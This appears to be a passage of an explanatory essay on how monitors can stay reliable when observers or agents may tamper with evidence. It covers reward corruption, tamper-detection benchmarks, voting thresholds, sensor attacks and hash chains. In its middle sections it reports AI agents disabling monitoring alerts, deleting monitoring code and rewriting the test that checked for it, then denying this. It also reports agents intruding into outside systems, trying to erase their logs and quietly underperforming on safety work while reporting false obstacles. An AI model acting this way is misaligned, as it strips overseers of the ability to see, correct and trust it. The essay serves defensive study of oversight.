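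They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a learner gets than one that knew the facts from the start. Their first theorem is that if corruption can take any form, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. A small example shows why. The robot can stand in the shower or work in the kitchen, and rewards run from 0 to 1.

| | World 1: the sensor is accurate | World 2: the sensor turns every reward upside down |
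|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in the shower | 1 | 1 |
| Observed reward in the kitchen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True reward in the shower | 1 | 0 |
| True reward in the kitchen | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The readings are the same in both worlds, so the robot must behave the same way in both. If it always stands in the shower, it loses nothing in World 1 and 0.8 per step in World 2, and if it always works in the kitchen, the losses are reversed. The best it can guarantee is an average loss of 0.4 per step, by dividing its time equally between the two. The general proof gives every possible world a mirror image of this kind. It resembles the proof by Kekatos and colleagues, in which the monitor could not distinguish a blocked report from an event that never happened.

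Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between the two rewards. They therefore consider an easier problem, in which designers can guarantee that some states are uncorrupted, only a limited number of the others are corrupt, the agent can move about freely, and good rewards are common. Even then, an agent can do about as badly as possible. With ten risky states, at most two of them corrupt, it may stay permanently in a state worth 0.1 when one worth 1 was available. This can happen even to an agent that knows about the corruption and aims for the true reward, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

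The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the shower's reading is the only evidence about the shower, and nothing contradicts it. The purchase contract has the same weakness if F's own announcement is the only evidence of payment.

An agent can do much better if it can learn about one state from another, for example when a human supervisor evaluates the shower while the robot is somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. Let q be the largest number of states from which the agent might receive corrupt information. If the agent can reach every state, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time, provided that it can observe each reward in at least one of two ways:

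- from a state that is known to be safe
- from more than 2q different states

If at most one view can be wrong (q = 1), three views of the same reward are enough to identify it, because at least two are correct and form a majority. An agent that aims for the true reward then has an average loss per step that shrinks over time.

The paper also considers an agent that chooses at random among many high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This makes the agent less likely to end up in a corrupt state when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

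The paper is about learners, but its condition on sources is useful for monitors too. The majority vote depends on a limit to the number of corrupt sources. If an agent can alter every source, no such limit holds. Adding more sources that the agent can alter doesn't help, but one source that it can't influence would be enough.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied what to do when no source is certainly safe. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, asked whether a detector could recognise cases in which every measurement looks good but the result is bad. They built four collections of test cases:

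- A short program may remove a diamond from a vault. Three checks examine the hardness and shine of the contents and the vault's printed description.
- In a story, an AI system has to reach a profit target. An auditor looks at the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the transactions, and in some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor instead of earning the money.
- A language model edits a text according to a list of conditions. The detector must work out from features of the edited text whether one particular condition held.
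- A computer program passes all its tests but may still be wrong.

The detector has reliable answers only for easy cases without tampering. For harder cases, it has only the measurements. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random genuine success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

One of the more successful methods starts from cases in which the measurements disagree. If the vault's contents are as hard as a diamond but don't shine like one, somebody may have tampered with one check and missed another. The detector learns what this partly successful tampering looks like, then looks for similar signs where all the measurements agree. This method did best on the stories but was still far from perfect. On the diamond cases, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came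 to a detector trained on the true answers. None of the methods made much progress on the computer programs.

The researchers created the tampering themselves, through templates and prompts, and used small models as detectors, so the results are weak evidence about tampering that a capable system devises for itself. They included the test cases in the detector's input to represent an AI that predicts how its work will be tested, which they considered very unlikely with the models of the time. Such prediction is more plausible now. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 blog post about two OpenAI models, thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. By then, OpenAI had also found its agents interfering with real monitoring.

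### The two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's *misalignment monitoring*, which alerts staff when it detects agents behaving in ways that conflict with people's intentions. Both were doing routine programming inside the company.

On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running the model GPT-6.1 Sol to create test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the monitoring in the agent's software later stalled. The agent decided that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts. It delegated the repair to a subagent, which agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The main agent then reversed its decision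 and had them turned off. The monitoring software kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

This is a simple case of suppression. Even if the stored findings were accurate and unaltered, they were useless to people who didn't know they existed. An alert channel is normally quiet when nothing is wrong, so its silence gave staff no reason to investigate. If staff had expected a regular summary, like the one Kekatos and colleagues require from each node, its absence would probably have revealed the problem, unless the agent could also fake the summary.

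In the other case, on 6 October, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a reference program into existing code. The reference program had no monitoring, and the agent removed the monitoring from the user's code to match. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitoring, itself a small observer, with one that required the monitoring to be absent. The agent then said the work was complete without mentioning the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitoring, it said no.

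Help Net Security adds that OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, and that no automatic system stopped either agent. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which a monitored agent started new work with the monitoring turned off.

OpenAI's account of the cause is tentative. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that the agents, after considering whether to preserve the safeguards, "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" them. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks this could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agent pursued its task too stubbornly. But the company says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation, and it is also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring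 and look for reasons to justify doing so.

OpenAI's disclosure establishes what the agents changed and what they told the users, as far as a company's account of its own records can, but not why they did so. OpenAI's report calls Astra's denial a false claim, while Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that the agent "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. A lie normally involves knowing the truth, and an agent that delegates work might lose track of what its subagent has done. The agent's earlier reasoning about whether to keep the monitoring counts against this innocent explanation but doesn't rule it out.

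Further experiments could help distinguish these possibilities. If the models don't understand why monitoring matters, explaining it should change their behaviour. If they tend to evade monitoring, they should interpret an ambiguous instruction loosely more often when it affects monitoring than when it affects other parts of a program. OpenAI plans to compare matched tasks, rerun agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity. This last method resembles the 2023 detectors, which also looked inside a model for signs of tampering.

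### The evidence trail of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it published a technical report on the incident in August.

Hugging Face could detect activity on its own systems, and it made the attack public before OpenAI had linked the attack to the evaluation. But Hugging Face could not see what the agents did inside OpenAI's network, so the account of the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI.

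Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the board and agents connecting to the internet without permission. By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage. According to OpenAI, its security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected server. The message board disappeared and then returned.

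The observers worked here. An accurate alert reached the right people, who misjudged it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company already had a suitable observer but wasn't using it where these agents were working.

After such an attack, an investigator can use the surviving records to establish when agents used the message board or connected to the internet, but has to infer any motive from what the agents did and wrote. An outside reviewer who arrives later can't recover actions that nobody recorded.

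Other incidents that year show that the observer's location matters. In a separate evaluation in July, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used outside accounts and services that its task did not require. OpenAI later reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the evaluation, discovered this when its security monitoring detected an unusual data transfer. This evidence did not depend on what the agent said about its work.

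Investigators had fewer records to work with when OpenAI agents gained access to Australian government websites, because some of the agents had used private or temporary accounts. The security company Asymmetric Security examined the agents' activity between March and September. According to La Nación's *Agentes fuera de control de OpenAI trataron de borrar rastros*, the company's report concludes that access to sensitive data cannot be ruled out without records. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) notes that the firm could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. An agent might choose a temporary account to hide, or because it is the easiest kind to open.

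La Nación also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had sometimes tried and failed to delete or falsify their activity history during internal tests. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful deletion is much harder to find than a failed one. In the autumn preprint *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that agents running on a user's own computer can delete or rewrite their activity logs, and sometimes do so unprompted when it improves their score.

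### Keeping the observer outside the agent's permissions

The observer and its records should lie outside the agent's permissions, so that the agent can't stop the observer, edit its settings, choose who receives its reports or alter its records. The evidence about motive is unsettled, but these restrictions work the same way whether an agent misreads an instruction or wants to avoid being watched.

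An instruction is not an adequate substitute for restricting an agent's permissions. Another agent had explicitly told the Astra agent never to disable the monitoring. When the Astra agent delegated the work to a subagent, it loosened that requirement, and both then took the looser wording to mean they could remove the monitoring. An agent has to interpret an instruction, but another program applies permissions regardless of how the agent interprets them. In the terms used for norms, restricting permissions is a small piece of regimentation inside a system that otherwise depends on enforcement.

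According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, OpenAI says that agents in Codex, its coding product, would find it hard to disable their monitoring because it runs in the service that processes the model's requests. The agent can't work without that service and can't access its controls. But monitoring is easier to disable in evaluations, because OpenAI doesn't require it for weaker models. The evaluation software therefore has to allow unmonitored runs, and an agent that sets up an evaluation can start one.

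The rule must also cover anything the agent creates, because even an observer the agent can't reach will miss a new program that the agent starts elsewhere. OpenAI has instructed Auto-Review, the program that checks its internal agents' actions, to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review has to detect an attempt before it can block it, so this is probably weaker protection than removing the permission. OpenAI also plans to require a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically stop any work that falls short.

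Even an observer that is well protected from tampering can be misled if it relies on text that the agent writes. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements in coding tasks described as safety research, against about 16 per cent in matching tasks described as capabilities work. In real safety work, it had sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of those sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Williams said that the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

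The US government has published advice on several of these points. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the main recommendations:

- An agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires. Security specialists call this *least privilege*. Few tasks require control over the agent's own monitoring, so the rule about observers is largely an application of it.
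- Any network access should go through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved destinations, and operators should watch for ways to run a model without monitoring.
- Operators should have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses.
- Operators should have shutdown policies for cases in which a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. They should check that the monitors and logs work before restarting the agents.

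When monitoring fails and the verdict is "unknown", the advice on shutdowns lets operators stop the agent without first deciding whether it has broken a rule.

The practices also define a *control incident*. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an agent must take significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. OpenAI's October cases seem to fit, since nobody told the agents to disable monitoring, although whether their actions were "significant" is debatable. The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions. If a hidden note told an agent to turn off its monitoring, the effect on the evidence would be the same, but turning it off would not by itself count as a control incident.

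TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the practices' monitoring advice covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. Those systems keep their own logs, which the agent doesn't write. The article's author co-founded the security company Mitiga and has an interest in such advice, but the argument fits the ranking of evidence for F's payment, which put a receipt from S above F's announcement.

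The article also recommends keeping such logs long enough for investigators to use them. It cites Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, which went undetected for 72 days. The agent could not have reached a log held on the police force's systems, but if those systems had deleted it after a month, investigators would have been too late to use it.

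## How many dishonest observers can a monitor tolerate?

The framework of Modgil and colleagues assigns each fact to one observer, so anyone who controls the bank's reports also controls the verdict on F's payment. The monitor could instead ask several observers about the same payment. S's bank could report it, and so could F's bank, the clearing house that moves money between the two banks, and an auditor who can look at S's accounts. The number of observers the monitor needs depends on how many may be dishonest and what they can do.

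### Outvoting false reports

Let *n* be the number of observers and *f* the largest number that may lie. The monitor doesn't know which ones lie. Suppose all *n* reports have arrived and the monitor knows who sent each one.

With f + 1 observers, the monitor can detect a lie, because at least one observer must be honest and will contradict a false report. But it can't identify who is lying. If the bank reports that F has paid and the auditor reports that F hasn't, the monitor can establish only that one of the reports is false.

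A monitor that decides by majority vote needs more honest observers than liars. If up to f of its n observers may lie, this means n − f > f, or at least 2f + 1 observers. The monitor can therefore tolerate one liar among three observers and two among five. Even if the liars coordinate, they have at most f votes against at least f + 1. With only 2f observers, the vote can tie, and the monitor cannot tell which half is lying because it would receive the same reports if the halves swapped roles.

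The count is higher if some reports may be missing when the monitor has to decide. Suppose that up to f observers may lie and that up to f reports may not have arrived by the deadline. The monitor can't assume that the missing reports are the liars'. Every liar may have answered promptly while f honest observers were stuck behind a slow connection. The counting then goes as follows:

1. The monitor must be able to decide with n − f reports.
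2. Up to f of these may be false, which leaves at least n − 2f honest ones.
3. The honest reports must outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f > f.
4. Therefore n > 3f, and the monitor needs at least 3f + 1 observers.

For example, with three observers and f = 1, the monitor may have only two reports at the deadline, one true and one false. With four observers, it has at least three reports, at least two of them true.

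| Dishonest observers (f) | To detect a lie, all reports in hand (f + 1) | To outvote the liars, all reports in hand (2f + 1) | To outvote them with f reports missing (3f + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

By the same reasoning, tolerating up to *l* liars and *s* missing reports, where *l* and *s* may differ, requires 2*l* + *s* + 1 observers. Each missing report therefore requires one extra observer, and each liar requires two.

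The monitor needs the larger group only because of the deadline. If it can wait, 2f + 1 observers are still enough. It can answer "unknown" until f + 1 observers have given the same answer, and then accept that answer. The f + 1 honest reports will eventually arrive, and f liars are too few to get a false answer accepted. This doesn't contradict the trilemma of Kekatos and colleagues, because their attacker can block any number of reports, while here at most f are missing and several observers see the same payment.

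All these numbers depend on an assumed value of f, and the monitor cannot tell from the reports whether that value is right. Someone who can register ten observers under different names, or bribe a majority of the existing ones, can push the number of dishonest observers above the f the designer assumed.

### When several parties must reach the same conclusion

So far, one monitor has collected all the reports. If F and S instead each run a monitor and want both to reach the same verdict, a dishonest bank could equivocate by telling F's monitor that F has paid and S's monitor that F hasn't.

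*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) poses this question for generals who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The paper proves that tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals if the messages are "oral", meaning that a sender can put anything in them, including a false account of what somebody else said.

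Three generals can't cope with even one traitor. To see why, let the bank be the commander and the two monitors its lieutenants, and compare two cases:

- The bank is honest and tells both monitors "paid". S's monitor is dishonest and tells F's monitor that the bank said "not paid".
- The bank is dishonest and tells F's monitor "paid" and S's monitor "not paid". S's monitor honestly passes on what it heard.

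F's monitor receives the same messages whether the bank is honest or equivocates. It must accept the bank's report when the bank is honest, so it must also accept it when the bank equivocates. By the same argument, S's monitor must accept the bank's report of "not paid". The two honest monitors therefore reach opposite verdicts when the bank equivocates.

The result extends to larger groups. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could each play the parts of m of them and so cope with one traitor, which the result rules out. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement, such as getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard as exact agreement.

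A fourth participant solves the problem for one traitor. Suppose an arbitrator runs a third monitor. The bank sends its report to all three monitors, each tells the other two what it received, and each takes the majority of the three values it holds. If the bank is honest and one monitor lies, each honest monitor has two true values and one false one, so its majority is true. If the bank is the traitor, all three monitors are honest and hold the same three values, so they reach the same result. For more traitors, the participants repeat the exchange in nested rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly, which is one reason this kind of replication is resource-intensive.

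The formula 3f + 1 has now appeared twice, for different reasons. A single monitor with a deadline needs that many observers because honest reports may be late. The generals need that many because a traitor can tell different people different things, even though every message sent arrives and a general can always detect when one was not sent.

Signatures remove this difficulty, because S's monitor can't forge the bank's signature and so can no longer invent a "not paid" from the bank. If the bank signs both "paid" and "not paid", the monitors exchange the two messages, see that the bank has contradicted itself, and apply a default they agreed on beforehand. Lamport and colleagues give a signed-message algorithm that works for any number of traitors.

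But signatures don't lower the other two thresholds, because a signed report can still be late or false. Lamport and colleagues note that, when applied to computers, their algorithms guarantee only that all working processors use the same input, which may be meaningless if it came from a faulty device. For an important input they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system.

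They also point out that honest devices can disagree. Two processors that read a clock while it is advancing may get different times. Similarly, one honest observer might check S's account just before F's payment arrives and another just after. A contract that relies on voting should therefore fix the moment when observers check, or honest observers may vote differently.

### Sensors of a physical system

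Voting works when all the observers report on the same fact. The sensors in a factory measure different things, such as temperature, pressure and flow, but physical laws connect these quantities, so a monitor can still check the readings against each other.

The simplest case looks like an ordinary vote. Suppose two thermometers in a cold store show 4 and 9 degrees. If an attacker may control one of them, either reading could be correct. If a third thermometer also shows 4 degrees, and at most one of the three is compromised, the temperature must be 4.

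Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give the general condition. They describe the system by two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state of the system, for example the temperature in every room, and A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The sensors' readings are y, and C describes what the sensors would show without interference. The attacker adds e to the readings, which is zero for honest sensors and can be any number for the others. The monitor knows A and C, the readings contain no random noise, and the attacker controls the same sensors throughout.

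The monitor can recover the state from T rounds of readings, whichever q sensors the attacker controls, if and only if every non-zero z satisfies

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

The vector z is the difference between two possible states, and supp lists the sensors whose readings differ between those states. The condition requires any two states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors, so that the monitor can still work out the state after losing any 2q sensors.

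The 2q comes from the same kind of tie as in voting. Suppose two states differ on only 2q sensors. The attacker takes over q of them and makes them match the wrong state, while the other q match the true one. The remaining sensors fit either state, so the monitor can't tell which q are compromised. With two thermometers, one of them compromised (q = 1), the states differ on only two sensors, and the monitor needs them to differ on more than two.

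Because the condition covers several rounds, a sensor can help check places where it is not installed. Suppose two adjoining rooms have one thermometer in the left room and two in the right, and heat passes through the wall at a known rate. If the left room is warmer than its thermometer shows, the right room will soon be warmer than expected. Any difference in temperature therefore eventually shows on all three thermometers. The monitor can tolerate one compromised thermometer, even the only one in the left room, but it needs an exact model of how the heat moves.

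As with votes, a monitor can detect an attack that uses more compromised sensors than it can correct for. *Linear system security* (2017) gives the example of a system with seven sensors in which an attacker must compromise at least five to go undetected, but only three to leave the monitor unable to determine the true state. An operator who can safely shut the system down after an alarm can therefore tolerate four compromised sensors, while one who has to keep it running can tolerate only two.

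Identifying which sensors are compromised can also take a lot of computation. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) describes it as a combinatorial problem. If 5 of 50 sensors are compromised, there are more than two million possible sets of 5. Both that paper and the work of Fawzi and colleagues therefore look for methods that avoid checking every set.

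Robots can check each other's reports by combining voting with physical limits on movement. *Tolerating Malicious Monitors in Detecting Misbehaving Robots*, by Bicchi, Fagiolini and colleagues, considers automated cars that check whether the others follow the rules of the road. A car can't see everything, so it relies on reports from other cars, some of which may invent a neighbour or hide one. It accepts a report about a car it can't see only if that car could have reached the stated position since its last confirmed one, and if at least m + 1 compatible reports support it, where m is the largest number of cars that might collude. The colluders therefore can't supply all the confirmations themselves. A true report is guaranteed enough support only if at least m + 1 honest cars can see the car in question. Since up to m of the cars that see it may be lying, at least 2m + 1 must see it in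 total, so tolerating more liars requires denser traffic.

### What independence is worth

The thresholds apply when at most f observers fail. The chance that more than f will fail depends largely on whether observers fail independently.

Suppose each of five observers is wrong about a payment 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong at once, which has the probability

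10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance of a shared failure that makes all five wrong together. The vote is wrong whenever that happens, and in 0.86 per cent of the remaining cases:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

The error rate has risen to about 5.8 per cent. The same calculation for other numbers of observers shows that extra observers then contribute little.

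| Observers | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, with a 5 per cent chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Adding observers cannot bring the risk of a wrong majority below 5 per cent. Only a small part of the increase arises because each observer is now wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. Even if each observer's total error rate stays at 10 per cent, with the shared failure accounting for 5 points of it, five observers still give a wrong majority about 5.1 per cent of the time.

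Shared software can compromise many observers at once, because one faulty or malicious update reaches every observer that runs it. A shared supplier can be just as bad. A monitor with seven observers can tolerate three liars, but if one cloud company hosts four of the observers, a single break-in there can give the attacker a majority. If no company hosts more than three, the attacker has to break into at least two companies to get a majority. A shared network mostly causes missing reports. A monitor with four observers can tolerate one liar and one missing report, but if two observers use the same line and it fails, the monitor may be left with one true report and one false one.

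If observers use the same language model, a misleading document that fools one will probably fool the rest, even if they run on separate machines. In the simulated swarm that Kekatos and colleagues tested, all four vehicles' language models accepted the same planted note. Models from different developers might make more varied mistakes, but they may have learned from much of the same text. A designer would therefore have to measure how often they are wrong at the same time.

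Observers can also depend on the same source without sharing any equipment. F's bank, S's bank and the auditor may all look up the payment in the clearing house's records. If those records are wrong, all three will honestly repeat the error, and the monitor will count one piece of evidence as three votes.

### Weighing observers instead of counting them

A simple vote gives the bank and S equal weight, though S has much more to gain from a false report. *Evidence-Based Electronic Contract Performance Monitoring* (Daskalopulu, Dimitrakos and Maibaum, 2002) proposes a more flexible approach for electronic markets. Each party gives its view of whether it and the other side have kept the contract. When these views conflict, a program called the controller forms an opinion from them, much as a judge would.

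They explore subjective logic as a way of doing this. In subjective logic, an opinion about a statement has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. A source that knows nothing has the opinion (0, 0, 1). The standard rule for combining two independent opinions is

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / k

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / k

u = u₁u₂ / k

where k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂. The rule gives more weight to the source that is less uncertain. Suppose the bank's opinion that F has paid is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and S's is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The combined opinion is about (0.72, 0.20, 0.09), which is close to the bank's.

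A dishonest source can exploit this by claiming to be certain. If S reports (0, 0.99, 0.01) instead, the combined opinion becomes about (0.07, 0.92, 0.01), and the monitor concludes that F almost certainly hasn't paid. Subjective logic's remedy is to discount each opinion according to how far the monitor trusts its source. If the monitor gives S a trust of 0.3 and treats the rest as uncertainty, S's claim shrinks to about (0, 0.30, 0.70), and the combined opinion returns to about (0.77, 0.14, 0.10). But the outcome now depends heavily on the trust value of 0.3, and the monitor needs some basis for setting it.

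The combination rule also assumes that the sources are independent. If the monitor counts the bank's opinion twice, its uncertainty falls from 0.10 to about 0.05 without any new evidence. The result is a degree of belief and carries no guarantee like the one that 2f + 1 observers provide against any f liars.

Robot teams often estimate trust from experience instead of setting it by hand. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022), agents on a grid try to agree on a value of 1 while faulty neighbours keep sending 0. Each agent gives every neighbour a trust score of 1 or 0 and ignores those scored 0. It learns which scores to change from a reward, which is +1 when the agent and all its neighbours hold the correct value and −1 otherwise. The agents reached agreement more often with this mechanism than without it.

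The test was fairly easy, since a faulty agent that always sends 0 doesn't try to hide. The training reward also depends on the correct answer, which a monitor doesn't normally have. An agent's learned rule for choosing whom to trust uses only its current scores, not the messages it receives, so if a different neighbour started lying after training, the agent would probably have to learn again.

Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, consider a more careful opponent. In their simulated taxi service, based on real demand in San Francisco, compromised vehicles report false positions to attract passengers and then don't collect them. The false positions are close to the real ones, which makes them hard to detect. The monitor therefore combines a trust estimate for each reported position with later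 outcomes, including whether the vehicle completes its pickups and how many requests expire. The researchers calibrated the trust estimates with data from real GPS spoofing.

Position evidence alone could miss attackers who misreported their positions only slightly, and these attackers could still disrupt the service. With both kinds of evidence, the monitor could remove enough attackers to restore stable routing. However, the attackers in this model never serve the passengers they attract, and none can create extra identities. A vehicle that lied about its position but completed most of its trips would leave much less evidence.

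Any score based on past behaviour has a related weakness. An observer can report a thousand small payments correctly and then lie about a large one. Its score was accurate until then, but measured its honesty only when it had little to gain by lying.

### A monitor that reads only messages

Some trust scores depend on whether agents' reports agree with each other. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) argues that a monitor that relies only on such reports can't tolerate any adversarial corruption of its inputs.

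The preprint is about radio access networks, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. A learned program shifts load between cells, and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified program if the network approaches overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from phones, which an attacker can buy or take over. Others come from counters inside the base station, which an attacker can influence by creating real traffic but can't forge.

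Al-Eryani shows that the condition from Fawzi and colleagues also applies to this kind of monitor. If an attacker can corrupt q channels, then to keep the network safe without needless interruptions, the monitor must be able to determine the state after losing any 2q channels. The main example is a ring of six cells with six phone channels and two counters, and its monitor tolerates one corrupt channel. An attacker who controls two can exploit an overload pattern that appears on only four of the eight channels by cancelling it on two of them. The pattern still appears on the other two, but the monitor can't distinguish a real overload from an attack on those two channels.

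The result about messages follows if every message depends on data that an attacker can reach. The monitor then has no secure channel to check the others against, so it can't tolerate any corrupt channels. This is consistent with the 2f + 1 threshold, which assumes that at least f + 1 reports are beyond the attacker's reach. For example, a majority vote among five honest agents doesn't help if an attacker has corrupted the measurements they all rely on.

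To test this, Al-Eryani built a monitor that gives each of five agents a trust weight based on how well its reports match what the others would expect. The agents read overlapping sets of channels and honestly reported what they inferred. During the attack, no agent's weight fell below 0.48, even though the network left its safe range at step 16 and the deviation in load reached 35.1, where 1 means overload. As a control, Al-Eryani altered one agent's report to make it wrong, and that agent's weight fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The monitor could therefore detect a single false report but gave no comparable signal when the attack misled the agents consistently.

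A weight of 0.48 is still well below full trust, so a monitor with a strict enough alarm might have reacted. The peak of 35.1 is also high largely because deviations in the simulated network grow by up to 48 per cent per step. The argument about messages doesn't depend on either number, but given these caveats, the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement of real networks.

Counters made a large difference in the same ring of six cells:

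| Base-station counters | Corrupt channels tolerated if any channel may be corrupt | Corrupt channels tolerated if only phone channels may be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

The monitor can determine the state from three counters alone, so it can tolerate corruption in all six phone channels. Two counters aren't enough, even if the monitor knows they are safe. With two, it tolerated two corrupt channels when the counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this.

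A monitor can sometimes tolerate more corruption if it has less to determine. In the original ring with two counters, it tolerates one corrupt channel if it has to determine the load of every cell, but three if it only has to determine whether the total is too high. Similarly, the monitor of the purchase contract only has to determine whether F's payment reached S's account, not what else happened there.

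If there aren't enough secure channels, the monitor can still avoid a false all-clear by considering every state that fits the readings and switching to the verified program if any is dangerous. In the simulated attack, such a monitor switched at step 13 and kept the deviation below 0.6. But an attacker can then force the switch at will by pushing the network close enough to its limits.

These results assume that the model is linear and that the attacker corrupts a fixed set of channels. The main equivalence holds only without measurement noise. The results also assume that the attacker can steer the network into the hidden pattern through the learned program, and knows exactly how the network behaves. When Al-Eryani gave the attacker a model with a 1 per cent error, the attack became detectable in 92 per cent of trials. None of the results apply if the attacker compromises the base station,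 because the counters are then no longer secure.

An operator who has to estimate the model from data may overestimate how many corrupt channels the network can tolerate. With a model fitted to 400 samples of the ring's output, the ring appeared to tolerate three, when the true number was one. Small errors in the fitted model made the hidden pattern faintly visible in the calculation, although any real measurement noise would have masked it. Al-Eryani therefore recommends stating how clearly a difference must show before it counts.

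## Can a record be kept that its keeper cannot quietly change?

A vote among observers gives a monitor an answer at the time, but disputes often start later. If S claims a year from now that F never paid, an arbitrator will have to rely on the logs of the bank, the gateway and the auditor, each of which will have had a year to edit its own. Several cryptographic techniques can make such edits visible, though none can prevent them. Engineers call a log *tamper-evident* if changes to it can be detected in this way.

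### Chaining the entries

The simplest design is a *hash chain*, in which the hash stored with each entry also covers the hash before it. Here is a bank's log with three entries, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 2: S pays its rent | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Day 5: F pays S 10,000 euros | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2) |
| 3 | Day 6: S pays its staff | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3) |

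Suppose the bank later changes the 10,000 in entry 2 to 1,000. The altered entry no longer matches h₂. If the bank replaces h₂ with the correct hash of the altered entry, h₃ stops matching, because the bank calculated h₃ from the old h₂. If it replaces h₃ too, the chain is consistent again. The hash function is public, so the bank needs no secret to do this. Somebody outside the bank can therefore detect the edit only if they have kept the original h₃. That one hash is enough, since it depends on every entry before it.

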